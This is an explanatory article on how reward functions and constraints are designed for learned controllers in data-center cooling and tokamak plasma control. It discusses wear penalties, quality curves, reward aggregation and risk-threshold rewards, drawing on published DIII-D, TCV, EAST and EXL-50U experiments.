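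Researchers disagree about how much extra power warmer chips draw. El-Sayed and colleagues found that electrical leakage added little power compared with server fans. But researchers at the Swedish institute RISE told DCD (*Warm data centers*) that processors drew more power when hotter under every cooling method they tested, including liquid. The RISE researchers recommend running data centers as cold as possible, especially where cool outdoor air is available.

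*Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) describes a two-layer predictive controller for a site with both liquid and air cooling. Its objective includes a weighted term for conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes among many scenarios. Such a term could make a controller account for a rare cooling failure if the scenarios include one.

### Why switching causes wear

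A large electric motor that starts directly from the mains draws several times its normal current, which heats the windings. A compressor's bearings wear more at startup, before they are fully lubricated. Valves wear at the seals and in the gears that turn them, so many small movements can cause as much wear as a few large ones. Rapid speed changes strain a fan's belts and bearings.

An energy reward can encourage frequent switching. At the plant Luo and colleagues studied, one chiller used less power than two at a cooling demand of about 200 tons, and two used less than one at 800 tons in similar weather. Somewhere in between, the two options use the same power. If demand fluctuates around that point, a controller that counts only energy will start or stop the second chiller each time demand crosses it, even though each switch saves very little.

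### Penalties, step limits and minimum run times

A switching penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward each time a machine starts or stops. In an invented example, suppose that switching to the right number of chillers saves 10 kW, worth $1.50 an hour, and that each switch causes $5 of wear. Switching then pays only if the saving lasts more than 3 hours and 20 minutes. A controller that predicts 15 minutes ahead counts only $0.38 of the saving, so it would never switch, even when the saving would last all day. The penalty works only if the planning horizon is long enough to include the benefits of switching.

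Engineers can also limit how much a command may change in one step. Lazic and colleagues did this for every fan and valve because large changes may degrade the hardware over time. They built the limit into the formula for the command:

new command = old command + Δ·tanh(z),

where Δ is the largest permitted change and z is the number that the optimizer adjusts. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no value of z can break the limit. A second operation keeps the result within the permitted range.

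A step limit does not restrict total movement, since a valve adjusted every 30 seconds could still move 2,880 times a day. The limit also slows the response to an emergency. If a valve may move by 2 percentage points per step, opening it from 40% to 80% takes ten minutes, which is as long as the 22 °C room takes to reach its temperature limit.

A minimum run time limits how many times a machine can switch by requiring a set period between switches. A two-hour minimum allows at most 12 switches a day. But the limit doesn't depend on how much switching saves, so the wear can exceed the savings. With the invented figures, 12 switches cause $60 of wear, while a full day of savings is worth $36.

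| Remedy | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switching penalty | Whether a switch is worth its cost | No firm maximum, and it needs a long horizon |
| Step limit | Size of each change | Allows constant small movements and slows emergency response |
| Minimum run time | Number of switches | Ignores the size of the benefit, and a wrong decision lasts for the whole period |

Reducing wear on the cooling machinery can conflict with protecting the servers. If valves move less, temperatures vary more, and that variation is associated with failures in the field records.

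### The two-hour rule in a commercial plant

In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled with the equipment maker Trane, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, and running time had to be spread across them over several weeks. The learned controller could not plan for either rule because its model predicted energy use and sensor readings only 15 minutes ahead. That is three control steps, compared with 24 steps in two hours and 8,064 in four weeks.

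Suppose demand is 500 tons and rising by 100 tons an hour, and one chiller can supply 600. After 15 minutes demand is only 525 tons, so turning off the second chiller appears safe and saves energy. But after an hour demand exceeds 600 tons, and the rule keeps the second chiller off for another hour while the water warms. Before stopping a chiller, the controller therefore has to predict whether the remaining ones can meet demand for the next two hours.

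The engineers wrote a rule by hand that sets the number of running chillers, based on past data and expert knowledge of safe numbers. They could have trained a model with a longer horizon instead, but the plant supplied little data, and they note that different horizons may need different inputs. The learned controller receives the rule's decision and chooses the remaining settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps and cooling towers. If the learned controller had also chosen the order in which chillers start, its energy-only reward would have favored giving the most running time to the most efficient chiller, such as one that staff had just cleaned.

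The handwritten rule makes the two-hour limit manageable, but it doesn't learn. Chillers lose capacity over months and years as mineral scale and dirt build up, so a threshold that was safe for a clean chiller may no longer be safe. The rule also makes it harder to tell how much of the plants' 9% and 13% savings came from learning, because the number of chillers strongly affects energy use and the team could not measure the rule's contribution.

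Luo and colleagues compared the learned controller's energy use and constraint violations with those of the conventional program, but did not report how often either one started a chiller or how far the valves moved. Studies of learned cooling rarely seem to report these measures. The two controllers ran on alternate days in the same plant, so its equipment logs would allow a direct comparison of chiller starts, pump starts and running hours.

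## Reward terms and coil limits in tokamak magnetic control

A bad coil command on a tokamak can lose the plasma within milliseconds, whereas a learned controller can wear down a chiller for years before anyone notices. The tokamak controller also has to balance many more goals at once. Degrave and colleagues combined those goals into one reward for the TCV tokamak, and later projects on other machines reused parts of their design.

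### The targets

The basic targets are the plasma's position and the plasma current, which is the total electric current around the ring. The plasma's outline is its last closed flux surface, the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself. Field lines outside it run into the wall. Degrave and colleagues specified the desired outline with 32 equally spaced points. They could also set targets for elongation, triangularity (how D-shaped the cross-section is) and X-points, where the poloidal field drops to zero and the outline crosses itself. Physicists call a plasma diverted when an X-point lies on its boundary, because particles that leak out then follow the field to a chosen part of the wall. A limited plasma touches the wall itself.

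Targets can change during a discharge, and the policy receives their latest values along with its sensor readings. In one test the policy took over the plasma and held its current at 110 kA, then raised it to 150 kA. It increased the elongation from 1.24 to 1.44, moved the plasma vertically by 10 cm, formed an X-point, and then undid these changes for a safe shutdown.

In conventional tokamak magnetic control, engineers compute coil currents in advance, then add separate PID loops for vertical position, radial position and plasma current, and usually another for the shape. The loops must not interfere with each other, and setting up a new plasma shape takes substantial work.

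### From errors to one reward

The TCV reward turns the targets into a single number in four steps:

1. Compute the difference between each target and its simulated value. For the outline, merge the 32 distances into one number.
2. Convert each difference into a quality between 0 and 1.
3. Combine the qualities, with weights, into one score between 0 and 1.
4. Scale the score so that one second of perfect control earns 100. The policy acts 10,000 times a second, so a perfect step earns 0.01.

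Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe a common conversion curve, which they call SoftPlus. It amounts to

quality = 2 / (1 + 19^z), where z = (error − good) / (bad − good),

with a maximum of 1. An error at the "good" value scores 1, and an error at the "bad" value scores 0.1. For the plasma shape, the 2022 settings were 0.5 cm and 5 cm, so an error of 2 cm scores 0.55. The curve never quite reaches zero, which means that even a badly wrong policy early in training earns slightly more when it improves.

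### Why the worst quality dominates

Suppose one policy has quality scores of 0.9 for current, 0.9 for shape and 0.2 for vertical position, and another scores 0.65 on all three. An operator would prefer the second policy, since a plasma far from its vertical target may hit the wall, but a plain average ranks it lower. Degrave and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean or a smooth maximum, both of which rank the second policy higher.

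| Way of combining | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Smooth maximum, α = −5 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The geometric mean of three qualities is the cube root of their product, so one low value pulls the whole score down. The smooth maximum is

Σ w·x·e^(αx) / Σ w·e^(αx),

where x is a quality, w its weight, and α a number that the designer chooses. Despite the name, a strongly negative α makes the result approach the smallest quality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary weighted average. The weights still matter in both methods, since a weight of 2 has the same effect as counting a component twice.

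Tracey and colleagues point out that a strongly negative α removes the incentive to improve anything except the worst component, which makes it harder for training to discover good behavior. The formula can even reverse the incentive. With α = −5 in the example, raising one of the 0.9 qualities to 1.0 lowers the combined score from 0.240 to 0.234, because the improved component gets less weight and the worst one gets more. The same happens when any component more than 0.2 above the combined score improves. The geometric mean avoids this problem because raising any quality raises the product.

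### Teaching limits by ending the simulation

A tokamak controller must follow its plasma targets and also stay within the machine's operational limits. Degrave and colleagues enforced these limits by stopping the simulation and giving the policy a large negative reward whenever it broke one. The limits included the maximum coil currents and the edge safety factor, which is the number of times a field line at the plasma's edge goes the long way around the ring for each time it goes the short way. This factor falls as the plasma current rises, and near 2 the plasma tends to disrupt, which means it collapses suddenly and releases its energy into the vessel. The simulator took five time steps for every command and checked the limits at each step.

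Without the negative reward, stopping the simulation would be a weak deterrent. The discount factor of 0.99 used in training limits the policy's effective horizon to about 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds, so a perfect policy loses only about 1 point of discounted future reward when a run ends. On the same scale, a second of perfect control is worth 100 points.

The reward at each step is never negative, so the policy also cannot gain by ending a run early. The building rewards discussed earlier consist mostly of negative terms. If breaking a limit ended the run, a policy could learn to break it to avoid further negative rewards, unless the penalty for doing so were large enough.

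The 10-millisecond horizon still makes it harder for the policy to learn to avoid problems that develop slowly. A penalty 50 milliseconds ahead counts for less than 1% of its value, so a coil current rising slowly toward its maximum has little effect on the policy until it is close. Reward terms that act at every step can help. Tracey and colleagues list four components of the 2022 reward for elongated plasmas, two of which concern the coils. One covers the currents in the poloidal field coils, and the other covers the ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current.

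The controller that Adishchev and colleagues simulated for the EAST tokamak in China shows how terms and limits can work together. The coils have a rated maximum of 12.5 kA. The policy cannot command more than that, and one reward component falls as any coil approaches it. The simulation stops if

- the edge safety factor falls below 2.0,
- the plasma current is more than 50 kA from its target,
- the boundary points are more than 20 cm from theirs, or
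- the gap between the highest and lowest currents in the central solenoid grows by more than 9.5 kA.

In three example runs, the largest coil current was 10.4 to 11.1 kA and the edge safety factor stayed above 5. But no limit applied to the safety factor at the plasma's center, which settled at 0.5 to 0.6. A central value below 1 commonly causes a repeating instability in the core.

Limits learned this way apply only during training. On the real machine, the TCV policy does not check its commands against a list of limits. Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and that a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions needs a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, a device that shuts the machine down automatically.

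### Power supplies that stick at zero

When the current in a TCV coil reverses direction and the controller commands too little voltage, the power supply can stick and deliver no current for an extended period. The simulator modeled each supply with a delay and voltage offsets, which would not produce this fault, so the policy could not learn about it by trial and error.

The power supply could stick when coil currents were near zero, so Degrave and colleagues added a reward term that discouraged currents in that range. The trained policy raised the voltage whenever a current changed direction, which moved the current through the range quickly. A similar term kept unwanted X-points from forming inside the vessel but outside the plasma.

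The reward term penalizes low current as a proxy for the fault, so a policy trained with it might avoid near-zero currents even in a coil that would work best there. The approach also works only for faults that engineers know about before training.

### A stable plasma with poor confinement

When the team asked only for a certain position and current, the policy produced the low-elongation plasma described at the start. This was a sensible solution because elongation earned no reward, and stretching the plasma could only increase the risk of a termination penalty. In the TCV experiments, the vertical instability grew at 150 Hz at an elongation of 1.44 and at 1.4 kHz at 1.9. A small vertical displacement therefore almost triples in about 7 milliseconds in the rounder plasma and 0.7 milliseconds in the taller one. The policy sends a command every 0.1 milliseconds, so it can send about 70 commands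 in that time for the rounder plasma and 7 for the taller one.

The rounder plasma also holds heat less well, so it could score highly even though its confinement was poor. Degrave and colleagues do not treat this as a failure. They argue that a good reward specifies as little as possible, which gives the learning algorithm the most freedom to find a solution.

In another experiment, TCV held two separate plasmas, or droplets, in the vessel at once. The reward only required the policy to keep each droplet in place while raising its current. Leaving shape out of the reward worked here because the operators had no preference about it. The policy adapted the droplets' shapes itself and kept both stable for the full 200 milliseconds.

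### Tracking errors on TCV

Degrave and colleagues considered errors of 5 kA in the plasma current and 2 cm in the shape a reasonable target. The table gives the root-mean-square errors on the real machine.

| Experiment | Plasma current | Shape | Other target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm | |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm | Elongation: 0.018 |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm | |
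| Triangularity of −0.8 | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm | Triangularity: 0.070 |
| "Snowflake" with two nearby X-points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm | X-points: 3.7 cm |

All the current and shape errors met the target. The shape errors are calculated from a reconstruction of the plasma made after the discharge. This reconstruction typically matches a visually determined boundary to within 1 cm, so it cannot reliably resolve the smallest errors. A root-mean-square error over 32 points and a whole time window can also hide a brief or local deviation.

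The team's case for reinforcement learning is that one design process produced all these shapes with only minor changes to the reward, and the experiments support that. They did not run a conventional controller on the same targets, so the experiments don't show whether a well-tuned one would have tracked them better or worse.

### Stricter scoring

Under the 2022 settings, any shape error below 0.5 cm scores 1, so reducing the error further does not raise the score. Tracey and colleagues tried a stricter curve in which only a zero error scores 1 and an error of 2.5 cm scores 0.1.

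| Shape error | Quality, 2022 settings | Quality, stricter settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The stricter curve cut the shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm in simulations where the policy only had to hold a simple plasma in its starting shape. Tightening the curve gradually during training reduced the error only to 0.49 cm. The team suspects that the changing reward made it harder for the critic to learn, because the same plasma received different scores at different times.

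On the snowflake, where the policy has to bring two X-points close together, policies trained with the stricter X-point curve from the start often never brought the second X-point to the right place. Their average X-point error was 1.20 cm, against 0.67 cm with the 2022 settings. When an X-point is several centimeters away, small improvements earn almost no extra reward under the strict curve, and the smooth maximum keeps progress on other objectives from raising the reward much. Training first with the looser curve and then with the strict one reduced the error to 0.29 cm. The same amount of extra training without the strict curve reduced it only to 0.54 cm.

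On the real TCV, the gains from stricter scoring were less consistent. Each row in this table is one policy for the simple plasma:

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Newer training software, 2022 reward settings | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Newer training software, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. The plasma's electrical resistance that day was near the edge of the policies' training range, and Tracey and colleagues suggest that the stricter policy may have been less robust to this. Each policy was tested on only one discharge, so the difference could also be due to chance. They conclude that, for this task, reducing the simulated error further would help little until the simulator matches the machine better.

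For the snowflake, stricter X-point scoring reduced the error on TCV from 3.66 to 1.74 cm. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over, and the 1.74 cm error covers only the period before control was lost. All these comparisons are between learned policies, with no conventional controller included.

### Errors that never go away

Learned policies can also hold a plasma steadily at slightly the wrong value. A PID controller corrects this with its integral term, which adds up the error over time and keeps adjusting the output until the error is gone. The TCV policy responds only to its current inputs, so it has no record of past errors.

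Tracey and colleagues gave the policy an extra input, the average error in plasma current since the start of the run. In simulation this considerably reduced the lasting error in current, while shape errors rose slightly. The reward stayed the same, so the lasting error came from the policy's lack of memory, not a badly chosen reward weight. An average over the whole run responds slowly late in a discharge, since after one second each new reading has a weight of only one ten-thousandth. The team mentions an average that gives more weight to recent errors as an alternative.

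They also cut the training time for one task from about 40 hours to 10 by dividing a long discharge into pieces and practicing them in parallel. Because the coil currents reset at the start of each piece, a policy could have learned to raise them aggressively without ever reaching their limits. To guard against this, some simulations covered the whole discharge, and the team saw no such behavior in simulation or in a test on TCV.

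Dividing the discharge also helped with a problem in the reward. In the original training for this task, the policy stalled for a long time at about 80 points out of 100. It could hold and move a limited plasma but had not learned to form an X-point, and it already earned most of the available reward from the other goals.

On the simulated EAST tokamak, Adishchev and colleagues added 1 to the reward at every step once the plasma was diverted, which doubled the maximum reward per step. The policy then stretched the plasma much faster than its targets required, because the bonus briefly outweighed the tracking errors. The team argues that the unusual shape may also make the transition smoother and more stable. The policy formed an X-point in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios and kept the plasma diverted to the end in 58%. For target currents of 300 to 350 kA, it did so in only 28%, and the team thinks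 many of the failed targets are out of reach without external heating.

### Shape control on DIII-D

The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego normally calculates the plasma's outline in real time from magnetic readings, and PID loops then correct the errors. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced both parts with a policy that converts the raw readings into commands for 18 coils, 4,000 times a second. The policy could run with or without a separate, faster loop for vertical stability.

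The reward depends on the average distance of the plasma boundary from its target and on the distances of the magnetic center and the X-point from theirs. Each distance is scored on a SoftPlus curve with a good value of 0 and a bad value of 8 cm, and a smooth maximum with α = −5 combines the scores. A training run ends if any distance exceeds 16 cm. The reward has no term for coil current or clearance from the wall. The simulation included the electronics that set the coil voltages, so the policy trained with realistic voltage limits.

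In a three-second test, the first controller kept the plasma's center on target despite stronger heating than in the reference discharge, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to higher plasma pressure and a 15% reduction in total coil currents, which let the plasma expand. The reward's boundary component may also have allowed it, because it averages the error over all boundary points and so gives little weight to a local bulge. If 31 of 32 points are on target and one is 8 cm too close to the wall, the average error is 0.25 cm and the quality is still 0.95. The EAST controller, built by the same company, uses a smooth maximum over its boundary points, which gives the worst point the most weight.

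The team trained later controllers on a wider range of plasma pressures, held constant during each run. These controllers kept the average shape error within 1.5 cm and the center error within 1 cm, and changes in heating had little visible effect. Across 11 discharges, the X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically. The reward did penalize the vertical error, since a 4 cm error scores only 0.37. The team traces this error to the simulator, which did not control how current was distributed near the plasma's edge.

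Switching off the fast vertical loop partway through one discharge did not affect control. Subbotin and colleagues do not compare the policy's errors with those of DIII-D's usual controller, so the experiments show that a policy can control the plasma without calculating the plasma's outline, but not that it is more accurate.

### Current and position on EXL-50U

Two studies on EXL-50U, a compact Chinese tokamak run by the energy company ENN, compared learned and conventional control on the real machine. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to control the plasma current and the radial and vertical position of the plasma's center. Their reward is the plain average of three qualities, with no term for shape or coil effort. The policy's commands cannot exceed the voltage limits of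 the power supplies, but the team says the policy has no hard guarantee on coil currents or plasma limits, so it needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock.

The team trained the policy in 30 to 40 minutes on a simple model that treats the plasma as a rigid object. It then controlled more than ten discharges, for up to 650 milliseconds at a time, while a fast PID loop handled vertical stability. The table compares one discharge under each controller, at a target current of 500 kA:

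| Error over 300 milliseconds | PID | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma current, mean | 5.8 kA | 5.9 kA |
| Plasma current, largest | 19.4 kA | 32.1 kA |
| Radial position, mean | 1.6 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Radial position, largest | 2.8 cm | 1.7 cm |

The policy held the radius better and the current less steadily. Guo and colleagues suggest that it prioritizes radial position, but their published formulas penalize errors in current more heavily. A 1% error in current lowers its quality by about 0.10, while a 1% error in radius lowers its quality by only 0.02. The formulas may not match the code exactly, because the reported training score of 98.6 is higher than the formulas' maximum of 96.7. Differences between the simple model and the real plasma could also explain why the policy controlled the radius better than the current.

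The policy drove two pairs of shaping coils to almost zero current because the reward did not depend on shape. It also shifted effort from one pair of position coils to another that moves the plasma radially more easily. Guo and colleagues call the strategy more efficient than PID but warn that the shift may reduce the vertical stability margin in high-performance plasmas. Like the low-elongation plasma on TCV, this is a side effect of a short list of goals, but here it could make the plasma less stable. The policy also could not fully sustain diverted plasmas, which change shape in ways the rigid model leaves out.

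### Vertical position on EXL-50U

Vertical control matters particularly on this machine. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, report that 38% of 251 recent discharges ended in disruption, and that loss of vertical control caused 77% of those. They trained a policy for this task alone, with the reward

r_t = |Z_(t−1)| − |Z_t|,

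where Z is the plasma's height above or below its target. Each step earns the distance by which the plasma moved closer. Without discounting, the rewards over a run add up to the starting error minus the final error, however much the plasma oscillated in between. Discounting restores a cost for errors along the way.

A training run ends if the plasma is 5 cm or more off target, and the published reward has no additional penalty for this. The policy only loses the reward it could have earned afterward. A plasma held exactly 5 cm off target also earns nothing, so losing the plasma scores no worse than a permanent 5 cm error. The TCV reward, by contrast, adds a large penalty for losing the plasma. The loss of future reward was enough for the policy to learn to stay near the target, but it would be a weak deterrent if the reward included another goal that the policy could pursue by taking risks.

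Xing and colleagues compared the policy in simulation with the machine's PID controller and with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a conventional method that uses a model to minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared voltage. They built the LQR and the policy from one discharge and tested them on a model of another. The policy's accumulated error, weighted toward later errors, was about twice that of PID, but the policy used 32% less voltage. The LQR never settled within 5 mm of the target.

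Adding an integral of past errors helped both the LQR and the policy. The policy's accumulated error fell to less than half that of PID, with 15% less voltage, and the LQR settled about as fast as PID. The comparison without the integral was partly unfair to the other two, since PID already had one.

In each of seven discharges on the real machine, PID controlled the plasma for 100 milliseconds and the policy controlled it for the next 100. Both usually kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm. The policy used less voltage in all seven, although its reward has no voltage term. PID always came first, so a steady change in the plasma during each discharge could account for some of the difference.

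The policy was less accurate when the plasma current began to fall at the end of a discharge. In one discharge it held the plasma close to its target for 100 milliseconds, but the plasma then drifted and oscillated as the current dropped. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training, and expect a controller for this phase to need a more robust design or a model that updates during the discharge.

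## Objectives for plasma performance, instability avoidance and shutdown

The magnetic rewards depend on a plasma's position, current and shape, but not on how much fusion it would produce. To increase fusion output, a controller has to raise the plasma's pressure, which also brings the plasma closer to instabilities that can end the discharge.

### Why high pressure is both the goal and the danger

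Fusion power depends on the plasma's density and temperature, and pressure is proportional to their product. At reactor temperatures, fusion power grows roughly with the square of pressure, so 10% more pressure gives about 21% more fusion power. Physicists usually quote the normalized pressure, β_N, which is the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, adjusted for the plasma's size, current and magnetic field.

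*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim et al., 2024) compares discharges by β_N/q², where q is the edge safety factor. Raising β_N from 1.7 to 2.3 improves this measure by 35%, and lowering q from 4 to 3 improves it by 78%. Both changes tend to make tearing instabilities more likely.

A tearing instability starts where magnetic field lines close on themselves, for example where a line goes the long way around the ring exactly twice for each short turn. The plasma's electrical resistance lets the lines break and reconnect into loops called magnetic islands. Heat crosses an island quickly, so the pressure drops. Pressure differences inside the plasma drive part of its current. An island flattens those differences, which reduces that current and can make the island grow.

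If the plasma rotates slowly, the island can lock to the wall and trigger a disruption. The plasma's heat then reaches the wall within milliseconds. As the plasma's current collapses, it drives currents through the vessel, and the magnetic field exerts large forces on the vessel. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the plasma-facing parts of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France.

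### A reward for pressure below a risk threshold

Physics codes that calculate tearing stability are too slow to use during a discharge, so Seo and colleagues trained a neural network on past DIII-D experiments, which they labeled as stable or tearing from magnetic sensor readings. The network takes in plasma profiles (values at points from the center to the edge) and the planned commands. It predicts β_N and the likelihood of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds ahead. The team calls this likelihood, which ranges from 0 to 1, "tearability", T.

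The same network served as the simulator for reinforcement learning. The reward is

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where k is a threshold that the designer chooses. The team trained controllers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next table applies the formula to three invented plasma states.

| Predicted state | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_N 1.7, T = 0.10 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
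| β_N 2.0, T = 0.45 | −0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| β_N 2.3, T = 0.65 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 2.3 |

The best-scoring state depends on the threshold k. Any state below the threshold scores higher than any state above it, because β_N is positive and k − T is not, so the limit needs no penalty weight. But the reward does not penalize risk below the threshold. When k is 0.5, a predicted risk of 0.49 does not lower the score any more than a risk of 0.05. If more pressure brings more risk, the best-scoring state therefore lies just under the threshold.

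The controller takes as input the profiles of electron density, electron temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure, each at 33 points. It sets the triangularity of the plasma's upper half and the total power of the neutral beams, which heat the plasma by firing fast atoms into it. Existing controllers turn these two commands into settings for eight beams and the magnetic coils, whereas the policy of Degrave and colleagues commanded coil voltages directly.

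Each training example started from a randomly chosen recorded plasma state, and the prediction for 25 milliseconds later determined the reward. The paper's reward formula does not include a command's later effects on the plasma.

### The discharges on DIII-D

The team tested the controllers under conditions similar to ITER's planned baseline, with an edge safety factor near 3 and little torque from the beams. Many DIII-D discharges under these conditions end in tearing instabilities. The team aimed to hold the plasma until the end of the flat top, the period of steady plasma current.

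| Discharge | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, β_N target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, β_N target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the end of the flat top |
| 193281 | Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the end of the flat top |
| 193282 | Learned, with 1.8 MW of added radio-frequency heating | Loss of plasma current control at 3.1 s, later disruption |

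With k = 0.5, the controller achieved a higher β_N summed over time than the stable reference. With k = 0.7, it raised the pressure more aggressively early on, and the predicted risk then stayed around 0.7.

The most cautious setting, k = 0.2, failed. The predicted risk stayed below 0.2 until 5 seconds, then rose. The controller cut the beam power until it reached a lower bound that the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement mode, where the edge insulates better. The team had not included this bound in training, and it prevented the controller from cutting power further as the risk rose. A controller that often sets low power is more likely to reach the bound.

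Lowering the power isn't always the right response to a high predicted risk of instability. Seo and colleagues show cases where more beam power reduces that risk, and argue that a simple rule that cuts power whenever the risk is high could make such a plasma less stable.

Every discharge in the session before 193277 disrupted except the low-pressure reference, while only two disrupted from 193277 on. This comparison is biased in favor of the learned controller, because the earlier group includes discharges in which tearing began before learned control started. Two of the four discharges under learned control in the table disrupted, and the loss of current control in 193282 was unrelated to the learned controller.

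### A limit that depends on a prediction

The reward penalizes predicted risk, so it limits actual risk only to the extent that the predictor is accurate in the states the controller reaches. If the model wrongly assigns a risk of 0.4 to a dangerous high-pressure state, training with k = 0.5 favors that state over safer states at lower pressure. An optimizer is likely to find such errors because they raise its reward.

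Some of the paper's evidence would not reveal this problem. After discharge 193280, the team calculated that tearability had stayed just below 0.5 throughout, but they used the same model that they had used to train the controller. In a separate test on 1,000 recorded plasma states, the controller reduced the predicted risk in 98.6% of the unstable states and raised predicted β_N in 90.7% of the stable ones. This test shows that the controller learned to pursue its reward, but it does not check whether the predictions were right.

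The plasma's behavior is better evidence. Two discharges stayed stable under learned control at higher pressure than the stable reference, and magnetic sensors detected no tearing in discharge 193280. Later analysis showed that the model could have predicted the tearing in discharge 193273 about 200 milliseconds in advance. In 193277, it predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption. These two correct predictions don't show how often the model misses an instability or raises a false alarm.

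Seo and colleagues checked that the inputs in their controlled discharges fell within the range of the training data. They also found that changing the measured electron temperature by 10% altered tearability by about 10% on average, and changing the density by 10% altered it by about 20%. If these are relative changes, a predicted risk of 0.45 could really be 0.54, which is over the threshold. The trend over time stayed the same, but the reward depends on whether tearability is above the threshold.

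The predictor also predicts only the start of an instability. After tearing began in discharge 193273, tearability fell back to zero although the plasma was about to disrupt. In that state the reward would again increase with pressure, so a controller needs a separate detector for tearing that has already begun.

### Follow-up work on tearing

Rothstein, Seo and colleagues describe a second DIII-D controller in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*. It uses risk predictions directly, without a learned policy, to steer microwave beams that heat the plasma and drive current in it. When the predicted risk exceeds a preset threshold, the controller aims a beam at the magnetic surface where tearing would start. Otherwise, the beam drives current elsewhere to improve performance.

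With everything except the microwave steering held constant, the controlled discharge kept a higher β_N than one without the controller. A false alarm reduces performance somewhat while the beam is diverted from its other use, but a disruption is a greater loss. Many of the same researchers worked on both controllers, so this work extends the first result and is not an independent replication.

*Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) instead chose each new experiment using a statistical model of earlier ones. Of the four DIII-D discharges it analyzes, three had tearing instabilities (one clear, one small and one very late) and one had none. The paper notes that tearing was hard to identify in some of the signals. Unclear cases like these can also introduce errors into risk models, which are trained on labels of whether tearing occurred.

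*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes the software that now runs several learned controllers on the tokamak. If an essential sensor reading is missing or fails an error check, the model that needs it does not run. A lower layer can also reject requests for beam power above its configured limits. Neither check detects a wrong prediction made from good data.

Ricardo Shousha, a co-author of the 2024 study, said in NEI Magazine's article *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions* that one large reward function could cover several types of instability. Each type would need its own predictor, and the controller could exploit errors in any of them.

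### Rotation control from past data

Rotating the plasma at different speeds at different depths can help suppress tearing, so physicists want to control the whole rotation profile, not just its average. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for this using only records of about 18,000 past DIII-D discharges. The policy sets beam power, beam torque, gas flow and microwave heating every 20 milliseconds. Its reward is minus the sum of squared differences between the actual and target rotation at 33 points.

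The reward has no term for stability, pressure or heating power, so whether the rotation profile helps prevent tearing depends on the target a person chooses.

The team trained 25 models of the plasma on the records and used a randomly chosen one for each simulated discharge. A policy that exploits an error in one model then tends to do badly in the others, which lowers the risk of exploitation except for errors that all 25 models share. The records also cover more than a decade, during which upgrades changed how the machine responds.

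In simulation, PPO had the lowest tracking error of 13 methods, 19% lower than that of a policy that imitated past discharges. But the tests used the average prediction of the same 25 models PPO had trained in, which gave it an advantage over methods that learned from the records alone.

The paper reports one discharge on the tokamak, number 203022. When the target changed, the policy adjusted the beams and gas, and the rotation moved in the right direction but stayed consistently off target. At one point the rotation near the core jumped, and the team could not find the cause.

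Sonker and colleagues attribute much of the difference to measurements. The models learned from smooth profiles that physicists reconstruct after a discharge, while the policy on the machine received noisy real-time estimates. The simulation also left out actuator delays. One discharge without a conventional controller for comparison can't show whether the policy is better than existing methods.

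### Scenario development

A scenario is the planned course of a discharge, including how its current, density and shape change over time. Designers usually propose a scenario, retune the controllers, simulate it and try again. Adishchev and colleagues want to replace the retuning with a single policy that accepts any targets within a range, so that each new proposal needs only one simulation. Their October 2026 paper studies, only in simulation, the rise in current at the start of a discharge on EAST.

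The policy's success depends mainly on the target current and the plasma's minor radius, r, which is half its width. Success, meaning that the plasma becomes diverted, is likely when

r > 0.204 × I − 37.8,

with r in centimeters and the current I in kiloamperes. At 300 kA the plasma needs a radius of about 23.5 cm, and at 350 kA about 33.7 cm. The tested radii ran from 24 to 36 cm, so at the highest current only the widest plasmas were likely to succeed.

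A designer could use this formula to discard scenarios before simulating them. But a failure may mean either that the plasma is physically impossible or that the policy is not good enough. Running another controller on the failed targets would help distinguish these cases, since any success would show that the policy was at fault.

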